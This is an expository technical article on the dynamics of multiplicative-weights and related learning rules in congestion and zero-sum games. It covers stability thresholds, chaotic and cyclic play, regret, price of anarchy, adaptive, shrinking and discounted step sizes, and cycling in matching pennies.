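With linear costs, each route's average cost over time is also the same as at equilibrium, so anyone who looked only at monthly averages would conclude that traffic had settled. But with two equal routes at a = 10, each route's share of drivers alternates between 0.855 and 0.145. Every day, 85.5% of drivers are on a route that costs 0.855αN, and the rest are on one that costs 0.145αN. The average driver's cost is therefore 0.752αN, compared with 0.5αN at equilibrium.

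To get a general formula, choose the unit of cost so that α + β = 1. Then α = 1 − b and β = b, and the average driver's cost on a given day is

N[(1−b)x² + b(1−x)²] = N[b(1−b) + (x−b)²]

The first term is the cost at equilibrium, and the second is the extra cost of being away from it. Because x averages to b, the long-run average of (x−b)² is the variance of x. A driver who always took the same route would pay Nb(1−b) on average, whichever route it was. This gives two formulas, which Chotibut and colleagues derived in 2019:

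average regret = N × variance of x

average social cost / lowest possible social cost = 1 + variance of x / (b(1−b))

Social cost here means the sum of all drivers' costs. If costs are measured in other units, the regret formula gains a factor of α + β, while the second formula stays the same.

| b | a | Long-run shares on route 1 | Variance | Cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.076 | 1.30 |
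| 0.5 | 10 | 0.855, 0.145 | 0.126 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.243 | 1.97 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0.937, 0.463 | 0.056 | 1.27 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.9999, 0.971, 0.129 | 0.163 | 1.78 |

Just above the threshold, the loss is small. For equal routes, the average ratio to the optimum starts at 1 when a = 8 and at first rises by 0.375 per unit of a. As a grows, it approaches 2, because nearly everyone takes the same route on any given day. For other values of b, the average ratio also cannot exceed 2, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean b has a variance of at most b(1−b). The ratio can be higher on a single day, as in the last row of the table, where it reaches 2.55 on the day when only 12.9% of drivers take route 1.

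The formulas also cover chaotic play if the long-run averages exist. In their work on natural invariant measures, Bielawski and colleagues show how to compute such averages from the distribution of shares that a run visits. The average share is b under every such distribution that puts no weight on the end points, but the variance can differ between distributions. If a game has two attractors, the starting point can therefore affect drivers' average travel time. *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games* proves that chaos can also make every individual worse off in a diverse population, where learners are not identical, even though the average behavior of the whole population still converges over time.

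### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists often measure the harm from selfish choices by the price of anarchy, which is the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. In the standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, one unit of traffic chooses between two routes. The first costs x when a share x of drivers use it, and the second always costs 1. At equilibrium everyone takes the first route, and the average cost is 1. An even split gives the lowest average cost, 3/4, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. No network with linear costs and a continuum of drivers has a higher price of anarchy.

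In the two-route game with costs αNx and βN(1−x), the price of anarchy is 1 because the equilibrium is also the optimum. Yet at a = 10 and b = 0.5, drivers indefinitely incur 1.5 times the optimal cost. This is consistent with the theory, because bounds on the price of anarchy extend to learning agents if their average regret vanishes, and it does not vanish with a fixed step size above the threshold. In this game, the extra cost and the average regret are equal when each is expressed as a fraction of the equilibrium cost.

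### Steeper costs

With linear costs, the loss is at most a factor of two. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss can be far larger when costs rise more steeply. Its example has two routes, each with a cost equal to its traffic raised to the power p. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum.

Their effective step size is ηNᵖ. At p = 1 this is half of the a used so far, which multiplies ηN by the sum of the two cost slopes, here 1 + 1. A small deviation d from the even split changes the cost difference, multiplied by η, by about ηNᵖ × p2²⁻ᵖ × d, and changes the log-odds by about 4d. One round therefore multiplies the deviation by 1 − ηNᵖ × p/2ᵖ, and the equilibrium loses stability at

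ηNᵖ = 2ᵖ⁺¹/p

For p = 1 this is 4, the same threshold as a = 8. Above it, almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle between some share σ and 1 − σ. This is an ordinary cycle, although Piliouras and colleagues call it chaotic in places, and their proof relies on there being no longer cycle. As the step size grows, σ goes to zero and the whole crowd switches routes every day. Each driver then meets twice the equilibrium traffic, and each driver's cost is 2ᵖ times the equilibrium cost.

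By comparison, the price of anarchy for polynomial costs of degree p grows only in proportion to p/ln p. The table gives the highest price of anarchy for each degree, which occurs in a Pigou network with a cost of xᵖ on the first route. The third column, calculated directly, gives the smallest step size at which the game has a two-round cycle.

| Power p | Equilibrium unstable above ηNᵖ = | Two-round cycle exists from about ηNᵖ = | Highest price of anarchy | Limit of cost relative to optimum |
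|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.6 | 2.15 | 16 |
| 10 | 205 | 9.4 | 3.51 | 1,024 |

When costs rise steeply, a step size below the stability threshold can still lead to a high-cost cycle, because the threshold concerns only small deviations from equilibrium. With p = 4 and ηN⁴ = 7.3, slightly below the threshold of 8, play settles at the even split if 60% of drivers start on route 1. If 80% start there, the share on route 1 ends up cycling between 4.7% and 95.3%, and drivers incur about 12.6 times the optimal cost. At p = 10, the equilibrium is stable against small deviations up to a step size of 205, but a high-cost cycle is possible from about 9.4.

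Bielawski and colleagues had already found this kind of coexistence with linear costs, for a rule other than MWU. That rule's penalty is negative entropy plus a second logarithmic term. Depending on where it starts, the same crowd either settles at the equilibrium or ends up in a cycle or chaos. They warn that checking stability near an equilibrium, a common practice in machine learning, cannot rule out chaos elsewhere.

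Rules that are not multiplicative can overshoot too. Piliouras and colleagues give an example with projected gradient descent, which multiplies the cost difference by the step size and subtracts the result from the share itself rather than from its log-odds. Route 2 always costs 2/3, while the cost of route 1 rises slowly until its share reaches 0.7 and steeply after that. With a step size of 1, the share of route 1 goes from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and back to 0.1. This is a cycle of length three, so the map is chaotic by the Li-Yorke theorem.

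### Would agents take steps this large?

Researchers who study regret usually scale costs to lie between 0 and 1 and choose small steps. In the linear two-route game, the highest possible cost occurs when the steeper route carries everyone. If this cost is 1, the stability threshold for η is the larger of 2/b and 2/(1−b), which is 4 for equal routes and more for any other split. The usual step size for T rounds, √(8 ln 2 / T), is about 0.07 for 1,000 rounds, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. Even for a single round it is only 2.35, so an agent who tunes η this way never reaches instability in this game.

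The small step does not make learning hopelessly slow here either. With equal routes and η = 0.07, a small deviation from equilibrium halves about every 19 rounds. At η = 4, if one route costs one unit more than the other, its odds relative to the other fall by 98% in a single round. An engineer who writes software for choosing routes or servers, and who knows the range of costs, has no reason to set η so high. Bielawski and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that careful tuning is perfectly reasonable in algorithm design, but they object to using it as a model of behavior.

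Part of that objection rests on experiments. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's learning model, Experience-Weighted Attraction, includes MWU as a special case. According to Bielawski and colleagues, studies that fit this model to people's choices find much larger learning rates than the regret bounds require. This counts against 0.07 as a description of people, but a rate can be far above 0.07 and still well below 4, so the relevant comparison is with the threshold for the particular game.

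Chotibut and colleagues also object to scaling costs so that the worst possible cost is one unit. In New York, that unit is the traffic jam that would result if every driver took the same road, so a regret of a few hundredths of a unit per day could be more than an entire normal commute. They estimate that it could take hundreds of years of driving to make such a regret negligible.

This problem is much worse when there are many routes and delays rise steeply with traffic. If ten equal routes have delays that grow as the fourth power of traffic, an even split gives each route only 1/10,000 of the worst-case delay. An agent that scales delays by the worst case and tunes its step size for 1,000 rounds uses η = 0.14. Near equilibrium, a deviation then takes about 12,800 rounds to halve, or 35 years at one trip a day. The traffic is stable mainly because the agents hardly react to ordinary delays.

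In the game with two equal routes, Piliouras and colleagues calculate that convergence near equilibrium is fastest at ηNᵖ = 2ᵖ/p, which is half the stability threshold. Finding this step size requires knowing the total traffic N and the power p. With p = 4, a 19% rise in traffic doubles N⁴, which is enough to bring agents using the best step size to the threshold. But agents do not need the best step size. At a tenth of it, small deviations still halve about every seven rounds, and traffic can roughly double before the cycle with long delays becomes possible. When delays are ordinary, agents who know their scale to within a factor of a few can therefore learn quickly and safely. Choosing a suitable step size is harder when demand is volatile or delays rise very steeply with traffic.

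Step sizes that shrink over time do not guarantee stability, because demand may grow. In the linear game, if η falls as 1/√n, where n is the round, and traffic grows as √n, the effective step size stays constant. Chotibut and colleagues point out that a crowd could then remain chaotic forever. With one round per day, traffic would have to grow tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000, which is implausible for commuters on fixed roads but possible for users of a new online service. With fourth-power costs, growth of 78% over the same period would keep the effective step size constant.

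Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations by Anuja Meetoo Appavoo, Seth Gilbert and Kian-Lee Tan, in which 20 mobile devices choose among three wireless networks. MWU and EXP3, a variant for agents who see only how well their chosen action did, failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule. In a later paper, Appavoo and colleagues attribute EXP3's poor performance mainly to slow stabilization. These results support the complaint that guarantees can take too long to matter, but they are not evidence that devices overshoot because their steps are too large.

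The model assumes that drivers keep the same learning rule even when they could do better by changing it, a weakness that supports the regret theorists. In the cycle at a = 10, a driver who stopped learning and always took the same route would face a third less delay than the crowd. One who noticed the alternation and took the emptier route each day would face less than a fifth of the crowd's delay. Either change is easy to discover and damps the swings if enough drivers make it. A two-round cycle therefore persists only if drivers cannot see the pattern or cannot change how they learn. Irregular play is harder to predict and exploit, but a driver would still do better by staying on one route, because regret is positive whenever the shares keep fluctuating.

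Data from a real system could settle much of this dispute without agreement on how to scale costs. In the linear game, the local gain k equals η times the cost at equilibrium. With equal routes and costs that grow as the pth power of traffic, k is p times that product. Instability near equilibrium begins at k = 2. At that threshold, if one route costs more than the other by 10% of the usual travel cost, the odds of choosing it fall in one round by 18% when p = 1, but by only 5% when p = 4. An observer would need to measure this response, how steeply costs rise at normal traffic levels, and what share of agents react to the same news at the same time. If only a fifth of drivers update on a given day, the gain for the whole crowd is about a fifth as large. The observer would also need daily counts, since monthly averages look the same whether traffic is steady or swinging between routes.

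## Unequal, adaptive and shrinking step sizes, and altered update rules

The stability threshold and the proofs of chaos for the two-route game assume that all drivers use the same fixed step size and the same exponential update rule. Real drivers would differ in how strongly they react, might change their step size as they learn, and might follow a different rule.

### Drivers with different step sizes

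Suppose the crowd consists of several types. Type i makes up a share cᵢ of the traffic, has effective step size aᵢ and takes route 1 with probability xᵢ. The total share on route 1 is X = Σ cᵢxᵢ. All drivers see the same cost difference, so each round gives

new log-odds of xᵢ = old log-odds of xᵢ − aᵢ(X − b)

Let s be the sum of X − b over all rounds so far. The log-odds of type i are then their starting value minus aᵢs, so this one number determines what every type does. It follows a map of its own:

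new s = s + X(s) − b

Bielawski and colleagues use this reduction for populations with any number of types, even infinitely many. It works because drivers in a crowd all face the same costs, whereas two separate agents face different ones. This is partly why unequal step sizes remain an open problem in the two-agent games that Wang and colleagues studied.

When s rises by a small amount d, xᵢ falls by aᵢxᵢ(1−xᵢ)d. The slope of the map is therefore 1 − k, where k = Σ cᵢaᵢxᵢ(1−xᵢ) is the average of the types' local gains. Since x(1−x) is never more than 1/4, k is below 2 everywhere if every aᵢ is below 8. Each round then brings s closer to its fixed point from any starting point. This is the convergence theorem of Bielawski and colleagues, but the calculation proves a slightly stronger result, because it only requires the average step size to be below 8. So s still converges with a few very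 reactive drivers if most of the others are slow.

The population can converge to different equilibria, because any combination of strategies with X = b is an equilibrium. In the paper's simplest example, b = 0.3, and half the drivers have step size A while the other half have 3A. The slow half start with a probability of 0.2 of taking route 1, and the fast half with 0.6. The table compares this population with one in which everyone starts at 0.4, which puts the same total traffic on route 1.

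| Start (slow, fast) | Equilibrium (slow, fast) | Equilibrium unstable above A = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.167, 0.433 | 4.57 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.347, 0.253 | 5.04 |

The stability threshold also depends on the starting point. At A = 4.8, only one of these two populations can settle, although both have the same routes, traffic and step sizes.

If b is not 1/2, the map eventually becomes chaotic as the step sizes of all types grow without limit. With large steps, even a small positive s puts nearly everyone on route 2 and a small negative s puts nearly everyone on route 1, so the types behave almost identically and the three-round argument for identical drivers applies again. Diversity therefore does not smooth out the swings, and when Bielawski and colleagues simulated 999 types with step sizes from 6 to 42 and a wide range of starts, play was still irregular after 20,000 rounds.

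The theorem requires all step sizes to grow, and a population can behave differently if some drivers hardly ever change their habits. Suppose the routes are equal, so b = 1/2, and half the drivers are of this kind, with 20% of them on route 1. The total is balanced only if 80% of the other half take route 1. For those drivers the game is as lopsided as one with b = 0.8, and a large enough step size makes their play chaotic. Equal routes therefore rule out chaos for identical drivers but not for mixed populations.

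Total traffic on route 1 still averages b over time, as it does with identical drivers. But once play is unstable, each type's average usually differs from its equilibrium value.

### Steps that respond to results

An agent could also change its step size as it learns. The best-known proposal is "win or learn fast", which Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso published in 2002. Under this rule, an agent takes small steps while it does better than its equilibrium strategy would, and large steps while it does worse.

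Matching pennies shows why this can work. Under gradient learning with very small steps, the two players' probabilities circle the equilibrium. At any moment, the winning player's probability is moving away from 1/2 and the losing player's is moving back towards it. If players learn faster when losing than when winning, the circle becomes an inward spiral. If they learn four times as fast when losing, the distance from equilibrium halves every quarter turn.

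According to Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, the method stabilizes all games with two players and two actions, but each agent has to know an equilibrium strategy in advance. For larger games, the evidence in favor of such methods is mostly empirical. Their own paper asks whether adaptive steps can also calm a large crowd in the two-route game. In the rules that they study, drivers keep a running average of past cost differences, each weighted by the step size of its round:

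rₙ = average of aᵢ(xᵢ − b) over the first n rounds

They then set the next step size to g(rₙ), where g is a continuous function with values between a positive minimum and a maximum. The idea is to explore with large steps when the routes have looked equally good on average, and to take smaller steps when one route has clearly been better.

For b other than 1/2, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that play is Li-Yorke chaotic if the minimum step size exceeds a threshold that depends on b. (The paper defines the effective step size as ηN divided by the sum of the cost slopes, but ηN should be multiplied by that sum.) Their proof uses two separate intervals, because the period-three theorem does not apply to a map that changes from round to round. Two rounds of the fixed-step map stretch each interval over both. As in Li and Yorke's proof, it follows that for any sequence of the two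 intervals, some starting point visits them in that order, though here only at certain rounds. The chaotic set consists of such starting points.

This result is less about adaptation than the paper's title suggests. The sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − b) is the total change in log-odds, which stays bounded, so its average rₙ goes to zero and the step size converges to the constant g(0). In the long run, drivers are using plain MWU with a large, fixed step. If g is highest at zero, as the authors intend, this is the largest step available. The rule then increases the step size as the running average approaches zero, even though the average is small because the swings cancel out.

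In the paper's numerical example, the step size adapts very little. With b = 0.4, a limiting step size of 26.85 and a start of 0.2, it stays within about 1.5% of its limit from the beginning. Even so, the adaptive run ends in irregular play while the fixed-step run ends in a cycle, because the game has two attractors and small early differences determine which one a run reaches. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues also stress that their chaotic set need not attract runs that start elsewhere, so typical runs may be periodic.

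A rule that responds to the swings avoids the problem. Suppose all drivers halve their step size whenever the better route changes from one day to the next. Each overshoot triggers a halving. Overshoots are impossible once a is at most 4, so there can be only finitely many halvings, and after the last one the share moves steadily towards b. The rule therefore converges from every start in the two-route game. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because its steps can become as small as the game requires.

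### Shrinking steps and growing demand

Drivers can also shrink their steps on a fixed schedule, as recommended in the theory of regret. In the two-route game this guarantees convergence if the steps shrink slowly enough that their sizes add up to infinity. One round of MWU multiplies the distance from equilibrium, measured in log-odds, by 1 − am, where m is an average of x(1−x) between the current state and the equilibrium. Since m is at most 1/4, the distance falls in every round once a is below 8, and the infinite sum of step sizes ensures that it falls to zero.

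Step sizes of a₁/√n or a₁/n in round n meet this condition. A step size of a₁/n² does not, because the steps add up to only 1.64a₁, so play can stop short of equilibrium. The schedule also affects the speed of convergence. With equal routes and a₁ = 2, a small deviation shrinks to a hundredth of its size in 22 rounds under a₁/√n, but takes about 3,200 rounds under a₁/n. A large initial step only delays convergence. If a₁ is 80, the step under a₁/√n falls to the threshold of 8 in round 100.

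All this assumes constant traffic. Traffic that grows in proportion to √n is enough to cancel the 1/√n schedule, and steady percentage growth eventually outpaces any schedule of this type. For example, the users of an online service might choose daily between two servers, with the number of users growing by 5% a month. Under the 1/√n schedule, the effective step size falls for about ten months, then starts to rise, and is back at its first-day value after six and a half years. With commuter traffic that grows by 2% a year, it starts to rise after 25 years and returns to its first-day value after almost three centuries. Agents can avoid this reversal by dividing costs by the recent average cost before they apply the step size.

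### The linear rule

Some changes to the update formula make large fixed steps safer. The linear rule multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost and rescales, whereas the exponential rule multiplies it by (1−ε) to the power of the cost. The two are nearly the same for small ε. Because probabilities cannot be negative, the linear rule requires ε times the highest possible cost to be below 1.

Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear rule converges in every congestion game under this cap, for any number of agents, each with its own ε. They use an inequality by Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon that also underlies a standard method for fitting hidden Markov models. The inequality applies to polynomials whose variables are probabilities and whose coefficients are all nonnegative. If each variable is multiplied by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it, and each set of probabilities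 is then rescaled to sum to one, the polynomial's value rises unless the variables were already at a fixed point.

Each term of the polynomial contributes a positive fraction of its total value. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of the polynomial's growth factor is at least the average of the logarithms of its terms' growth factors, weighted by these fractions. The update gives the new probabilities that maximize this average. Leaving the probabilities unchanged would make the average zero, so the maximum cannot be negative and the polynomial cannot decrease. The argument fails if coefficients are negative, because the fractions could no longer serve as weights.

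In the game with two agents and two identical bins, let p₁ and p₂ be the first agent's probabilities for the bins and q₁ and q₂ the second agent's. The right polynomial, for a common ε, is

Q = (1/ε − 1)(p₁ + p₂ + q₁ + q₂) + ½(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

Its derivative with respect to p₁ is 1/ε − 1 + q₂/2. This equals 1/ε − (1+q₁)/2, which is 1/ε minus the first agent's expected cost in bin 1. Multiplying p₁ by this derivative and rescaling gives the linear rule. The coefficients are nonnegative when ε is at most 1, which is the reason for the cap. The first bracket always equals 2, and the second is the probability that the agents choose different bins. Each round therefore raises this probability, which is the same as lowering the expected potential.

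When the potential falls in every round, play approaches the fixed points of the update rule. To conclude that it reaches a Nash equilibrium, Palaiopanos and colleagues also assume that the fixed points are isolated and every action starts with positive probability. If play converged to a state where some unused action had a lower loss than average, that action's probability would rise as play neared that state, so it could not go to zero.

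At η = 10, identical agents in this game alternate between 0.855 and 0.145 under the exponential rule. Under the linear rule with the same ε, they move from 0.855 almost exactly to 1/2 in one round. Part of this difference comes from how ε is defined. Near the equilibrium, the linear rule with this ε behaves like MWU with a step size of only about 4, and the exponential rule also converges at that step size.

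The cap is sufficient when each bin's cost is proportional to its load, but the claim for every congestion game is too strong. The proof needs a single polynomial that yields the costs of all agents, and with other cost functions some of its coefficients can be negative even under the cap. For example, suppose four agents choose between two bins, and an agent's cost is 0.1 if alone in a bin and 1 if sharing it with any number of others. With ε = 0.99 and each agent starting with a probability of 0.6 of choosing bin 1, the expected cost is 0.9424 in bin 1 and 0.8056 in bin 2. The linear rule therefore multiplies the two probabilities by 0.067 and 0.202 before rescaling. The probability of bin 1 drops to 0.33, and the expected potential rises from 2.34 to 2.39 when it should fall. Over further rounds, the probability of bin 1 ends up cycling between about 0.88 and 0.12.

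This happens because 1 − ε × cost is close to zero when the cost is near the cap, so a small difference in cost changes the probabilities greatly. In this example, the even split is stable again once ε is below about 0.95. Every congestion game has a positive threshold for ε below which a suitable polynomial exists and the argument holds. The linear rule works with large steps in many games, but like the exponential rule, it can need a smaller step when costs rise abruptly.

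### Three rules with the same limit

When agents learn from payoffs instead of costs, the linear rule, unlike MWU, converges at every step size in the two-action congestion game of Falniowski and Mertikopoulos. They also study a third rule, called imitation, which has the same replicator limit. As in the two-route game, b is the equilibrium share of the first action and k is the local gain.

The linear rule needs no cap here, because payoffs in this game are never negative. Under imitation, each agent compares itself with a randomly chosen member of the population and, if the other did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. This gives

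new x = x − a x(1−x)(x − b)

| Rule | Multiplier of a small deviation | Equilibrium unstable | Li-Yorke chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with payoffs | 1/(1+k) | never | never |
| Imitation | 1 − k | when k > 2, for b between 1/3 and 2/3 | proved for b between 0.444 and 0.556, near the largest allowed step |
| MWU | 1 − k | when k > 2 | for every b except 1/2, at large steps |

The linear rule does not overshoot for large k, because only the ratio of the two payoffs then matters. If the step size grows without limit, a single round takes the population from any mixed state to b.

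The largest step size allowed for imitation is the smaller of 4/b² and 4/(1−b)², because a larger one could take x outside the range from 0 to 1. At b = 0.7 this limit is 8.2, below the 9.5 at which instability would start, so play always converges. At b = 0.5 the limit is 16 and instability starts at 8. Chaos is then possible even though the two actions are equally good, whereas MWU produces only a two-round cycle in this case.

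When both rules become chaotic, they can do so at very different step sizes. At b = 0.45, both lose stability at a = 8.1, but Falniowski and Mertikopoulos find cycles of length three at a = 12.5 for imitation and not until about a = 55.5 for MWU. This difference can't be predicted from the threshold at k = 2, which is the same for both rules.

### Other penalties

MWU is one of the penalty-based rules described earlier, a family called follow-the-regularized-leader. For a penalty r(x), Bielawski and colleagues derive a general stability condition. One round subtracts a(x − b) from the slope of the penalty, r′(x). A small deviation d from equilibrium changes this slope by r″(b)d, so the update multiplies the deviation by 1 − a/r″(b). The equilibrium is stable when

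a < 2r″(b)

For negative entropy, r″(b) = 1/(b(1−b)), which gives the MWU threshold. The table also includes two other common penalties: a Tsallis entropy, which uses square roots of the probabilities instead of logarithms, and the log-barrier, −ln x − ln(1−x).

| Penalty | Threshold at b = 0.5 | Threshold at b = 0.7 | Threshold at b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy (MWU) | 8 | 9.5 | 22.2 |
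| Tsallis entropy | 5.7 | 7.8 | 32.8 |
| Log-barrier | 16 | 26.3 | 202 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because doubling a penalty has the same effect as halving the step size. From b = 0.5 to b = 0.9, the threshold rises by a factor of 2.8 for MWU and 12.7 for the log-barrier. Agents with a log-barrier change small probabilities very slowly, which makes them much more stable in lopsided games.

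For these three penalties, every start that uses both routes leads to equilibrium when a is below the threshold. None of them prevents chaos at large steps. Bielawski and colleagues prove that if b is not 1/2, every rule in the family becomes chaotic when a is large enough, provided the penalty is symmetric and convex and becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1. The three-round argument for MWU works for all these rules because they add up past costs in the same way.

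For the rule with an added logarithmic term, the paper proves that chaos can coexist with a stable equilibrium. The proof uses b = 0.61 and a = 3.25, just below the threshold of 3.28. If the initial share is between 0.9559 and 0.956, the share is above 0.99 after two rounds and between 0.65 and 0.8 after six. When two rounds are counted as one step, the share is above its initial value after one step and below it after three, which is enough to imply chaos.

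### Forgetting old costs

All rules in this family give the first day's costs as much weight as yesterday's. Experiments on human learning suggest that people discount the past, although the amount varies widely between games. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, add discounting to MWU in the two-route game. A discount factor σ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agents forget in each round:

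new log-odds = (1−σ) × old log-odds − a(x − b)

At σ = 0 this is MWU, and at σ = 1 agents respond only to the latest costs. Forgetting removes the effect of different starts, because the gap between the log-odds of two drivers with the same step size shrinks by a factor of 1−σ every round. It also moves the fixed point. At the new fixed point x̄, the cost difference has to make up for what the agents forget:

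a(x̄ − b) = −σ × log-odds of x̄

This puts x̄ between b and 1/2. For instance, with b = 0.3, a = 5 and σ = 0.5, play settles at 0.358, where route 1 still has a higher cost than route 2.

The stability condition follows as before. A deviation of d in probability is a deviation of d/(x̄(1−x̄)) in log-odds. The update keeps a fraction 1−σ of it and subtracts ad. In probability, this leaves

new deviation ≈ [1 − σ − ax̄(1−x̄)] × d

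The fixed point is therefore stable when

ax̄(1−x̄) < 2 − σ

Bielawski and colleagues prove that play then converges to x̄ from every start that uses both routes. Forgetting lowers the stability threshold. With equal routes, the threshold is 4(2−σ), which is 8 without forgetting, 6 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 1. The effect is stronger in lopsided games, where x̄ is closer to an even split than b is. Under MWU, any step size is stable if the game is lopsided enough, but with σ = 0.5, no game of this kind is stable once a exceeds about 37.

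Discounting can nevertheless prevent chaos. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, show that play remains predictable at every step size if

(1−σ)/(2−σ) < b < 1/(2−σ)

When the fixed point is unstable and a is large, almost every starting point leads to a cycle that repeats every two rounds. Outside this range of b, a large enough step size produces chaos.

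The range follows from the case where a is very large, so that nearly everyone takes the same route in any given round. Let z be the log-odds divided by a. If z is positive, everyone takes route 1, and the next z is (1−σ)z − (1−b). If z is negative, everyone takes route 2, and the next z is (1−σ)z + b. A two-round cycle has one positive and one negative value. Solving for the cycle shows that the first value is positive only if b > (1−σ)(1−b), which is the lower limit of the range. Requiring the second value to be negative gives the upper limit.

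For b below 1/2, the condition means that σ must exceed (1−2b)/(1−b). This threshold is 1/3 at b = 0.4 and 0.89 at b = 0.1, where agents must almost completely ignore everything before the latest round. The simulations in both papers agree with this condition. At b = 0.4, chaos still occurs with σ = 0.25, but only at larger step sizes, while with σ = 0.5 the behavior is never more complicated than a two-round cycle.

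The cycle is easier to predict than chaos, but it does not lower the drivers' costs. With b = 0.4, σ = 0.5 and a = 35, route 1 carries about 99% of the traffic one day and almost none the next. Its average share is 0.496 rather than the equilibrium share of 0.4, because with discounting the average no longer has to match the equilibrium. Drivers incur 2.06 times the optimal cost. Under plain MWU, the long-run average cost in this game is never more than twice the optimum, even when play is chaotic.

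## Zero-sum games: why a smaller step does not stop the cycling

In the two-route game, play always settles if the steps are small enough. This is not true of matching pennies, or of any other two-player zero-sum game whose only equilibrium uses every action. If both players update simultaneously by MWU with any fixed step size, they move away from the equilibrium, though more slowly when the step is smaller.

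### Orbits under the replicator equation

Zero-sum games are easier to describe with payoffs than with costs, so here MWU multiplies each probability by exp(η × payoff). Let x and y be the players' current strategies, and x* and y* their equilibrium strategies. An equilibrium is interior if it gives every action positive probability.

The relative entropy from x* to x, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

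Σᵢ x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ)

Let D be the sum of the two players' relative entropies. D goes to infinity if the probability of any action used in equilibrium goes to zero.

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of an action's probability rises at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff. The first player's relative entropy therefore changes at the rate

(payoff of x against y) − (payoff of x* against y)

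and the second player's changes in the same way. In the sum of the two rates, the payoffs of x and y against each other cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. At an interior equilibrium each player is indifferent between all actions, so x* gets the same payoff against every y, and y* gets the opposite payoff against every x. These terms cancel too, so D never changes.

In matching pennies, the states with a given D form a closed loop around the equilibrium, and play circles along it forever. With more actions, paths can be more complicated. For these games, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, add a second conserved quantity. They follow a set of starting points in the space of cumulative payoff differences and show that its volume stays constant, because a player's payoffs depend only on the opponent's strategy.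 If the set stays inside a bounded region, it must eventually overlap a position it occupied earlier. Henri Poincaré's 1890 recurrence theorem then implies that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

This recurrence holds for the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family in continuous time, even if the two players use different penalties. It also holds for networks of players who each play zero-sum games with their neighbors. Each player's average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than the usual 1/√T in discrete time, so regret can be low even when play is not settling. Swap regret is a stricter measure that compares a player's results with what the player would have earned by consistently replacing one action with another. Piliouras and colleagues show that even swap regret can vanish at the best possible rate while play is chaotic.

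### What a finite step adds

In one round of MWU, the first player's relative entropy changes by

ln Σᵢ xᵢ exp(ηuᵢ) − η Σᵢ x*ᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the payoff of action i against y. For small η, the first term is

η × (average payoff) + (η²/2) × (variance of the payoffs) + terms of order η³

The variance is taken over the player's own actions, weighted by their current probabilities, so it measures how unequally the actions are doing. The terms of order η are the replicator rates multiplied by η, and they cancel between the players as before. What remains is

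change in D ≈ (η²/2) × (variance of player 1's payoffs + variance of player 2's payoffs)

The approximation gives the size of the change in D, but D cannot fall at any step size, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never less than the average of the exponents. When every action is in use, D stays the same only if each player's actions all earn the same payoff, which means that play is already at an equilibrium.

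Bailey and Piliouras (2018, *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*) and Cheung (2018, *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*) found this result independently. It also holds when players have different step sizes, if each player's relative entropy in D is divided by that player's step size.

A smaller step slows the outward drift but doesn't stop it. The replicator path curves around the equilibrium, while each MWU step follows a straight tangent line in log-odds and ends slightly outside the curve. Halving η cuts the outward error of each round to a quarter but doubles the number of rounds in a loop, so the error per loop is halved. However small η is, some error remains in each loop, and it accumulates as the loops continue.

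### Matching pennies

Let the winner of each round get 1 and the loser −1, and let x and y now be the two players' probabilities of heads. The first player wants to match. Heads earns that player 2y − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2y, a difference of 4(y − 1/2). The second player has the opposite interest, so the updates are

new log-odds of x = old log-odds of x + 4η(y − 1/2)

new log-odds of y = old log-odds of y − 4η(x − 1/2)

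Suppose that x = 0.6, y = 0.5 and η = 0.1. Heads and tails have the same expected payoff for the first player, so x stays at 0.6. The second player's log-odds fall by 0.04, which lowers y to 0.49. D rises from 0.0204 to 0.0206. The formula gives the same increase, since the variance of the second player's payoffs is 0.04 and η²/2 is 0.005, and their product is 0.0002.

Near equilibrium, a log-odds of u corresponds to a deviation of about u/4 in probability. If u and v are the log-odds of x and y, the updates become

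new u = u + ηv

new v = v − ηu

Squaring and adding gives (new u)² + (new v)² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²). Each round rotates the pair (u, v) by an angle of about η and multiplies its distance from equilibrium by √(1+η²).

| Step size η | Rounds per loop | Growth in distance per loop | Rounds until distance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 628 | 3% | 13,900 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 37% | 139 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 350% | 6 |

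A smaller step does not stop the cycling in matching pennies because each step points around the equilibrium rather than towards it. Steps in the two-route game do point towards the equilibrium, so they do harm only if they are too long.

The outward drift depends on the players updating simultaneously, but the circling does not. If they take turns, so that the second player reacts to the first player's new strategy, one full round preserves area in the plane of the two log-odds. For η below 2, play that starts near equilibrium then keeps circling at about the same distance from it.

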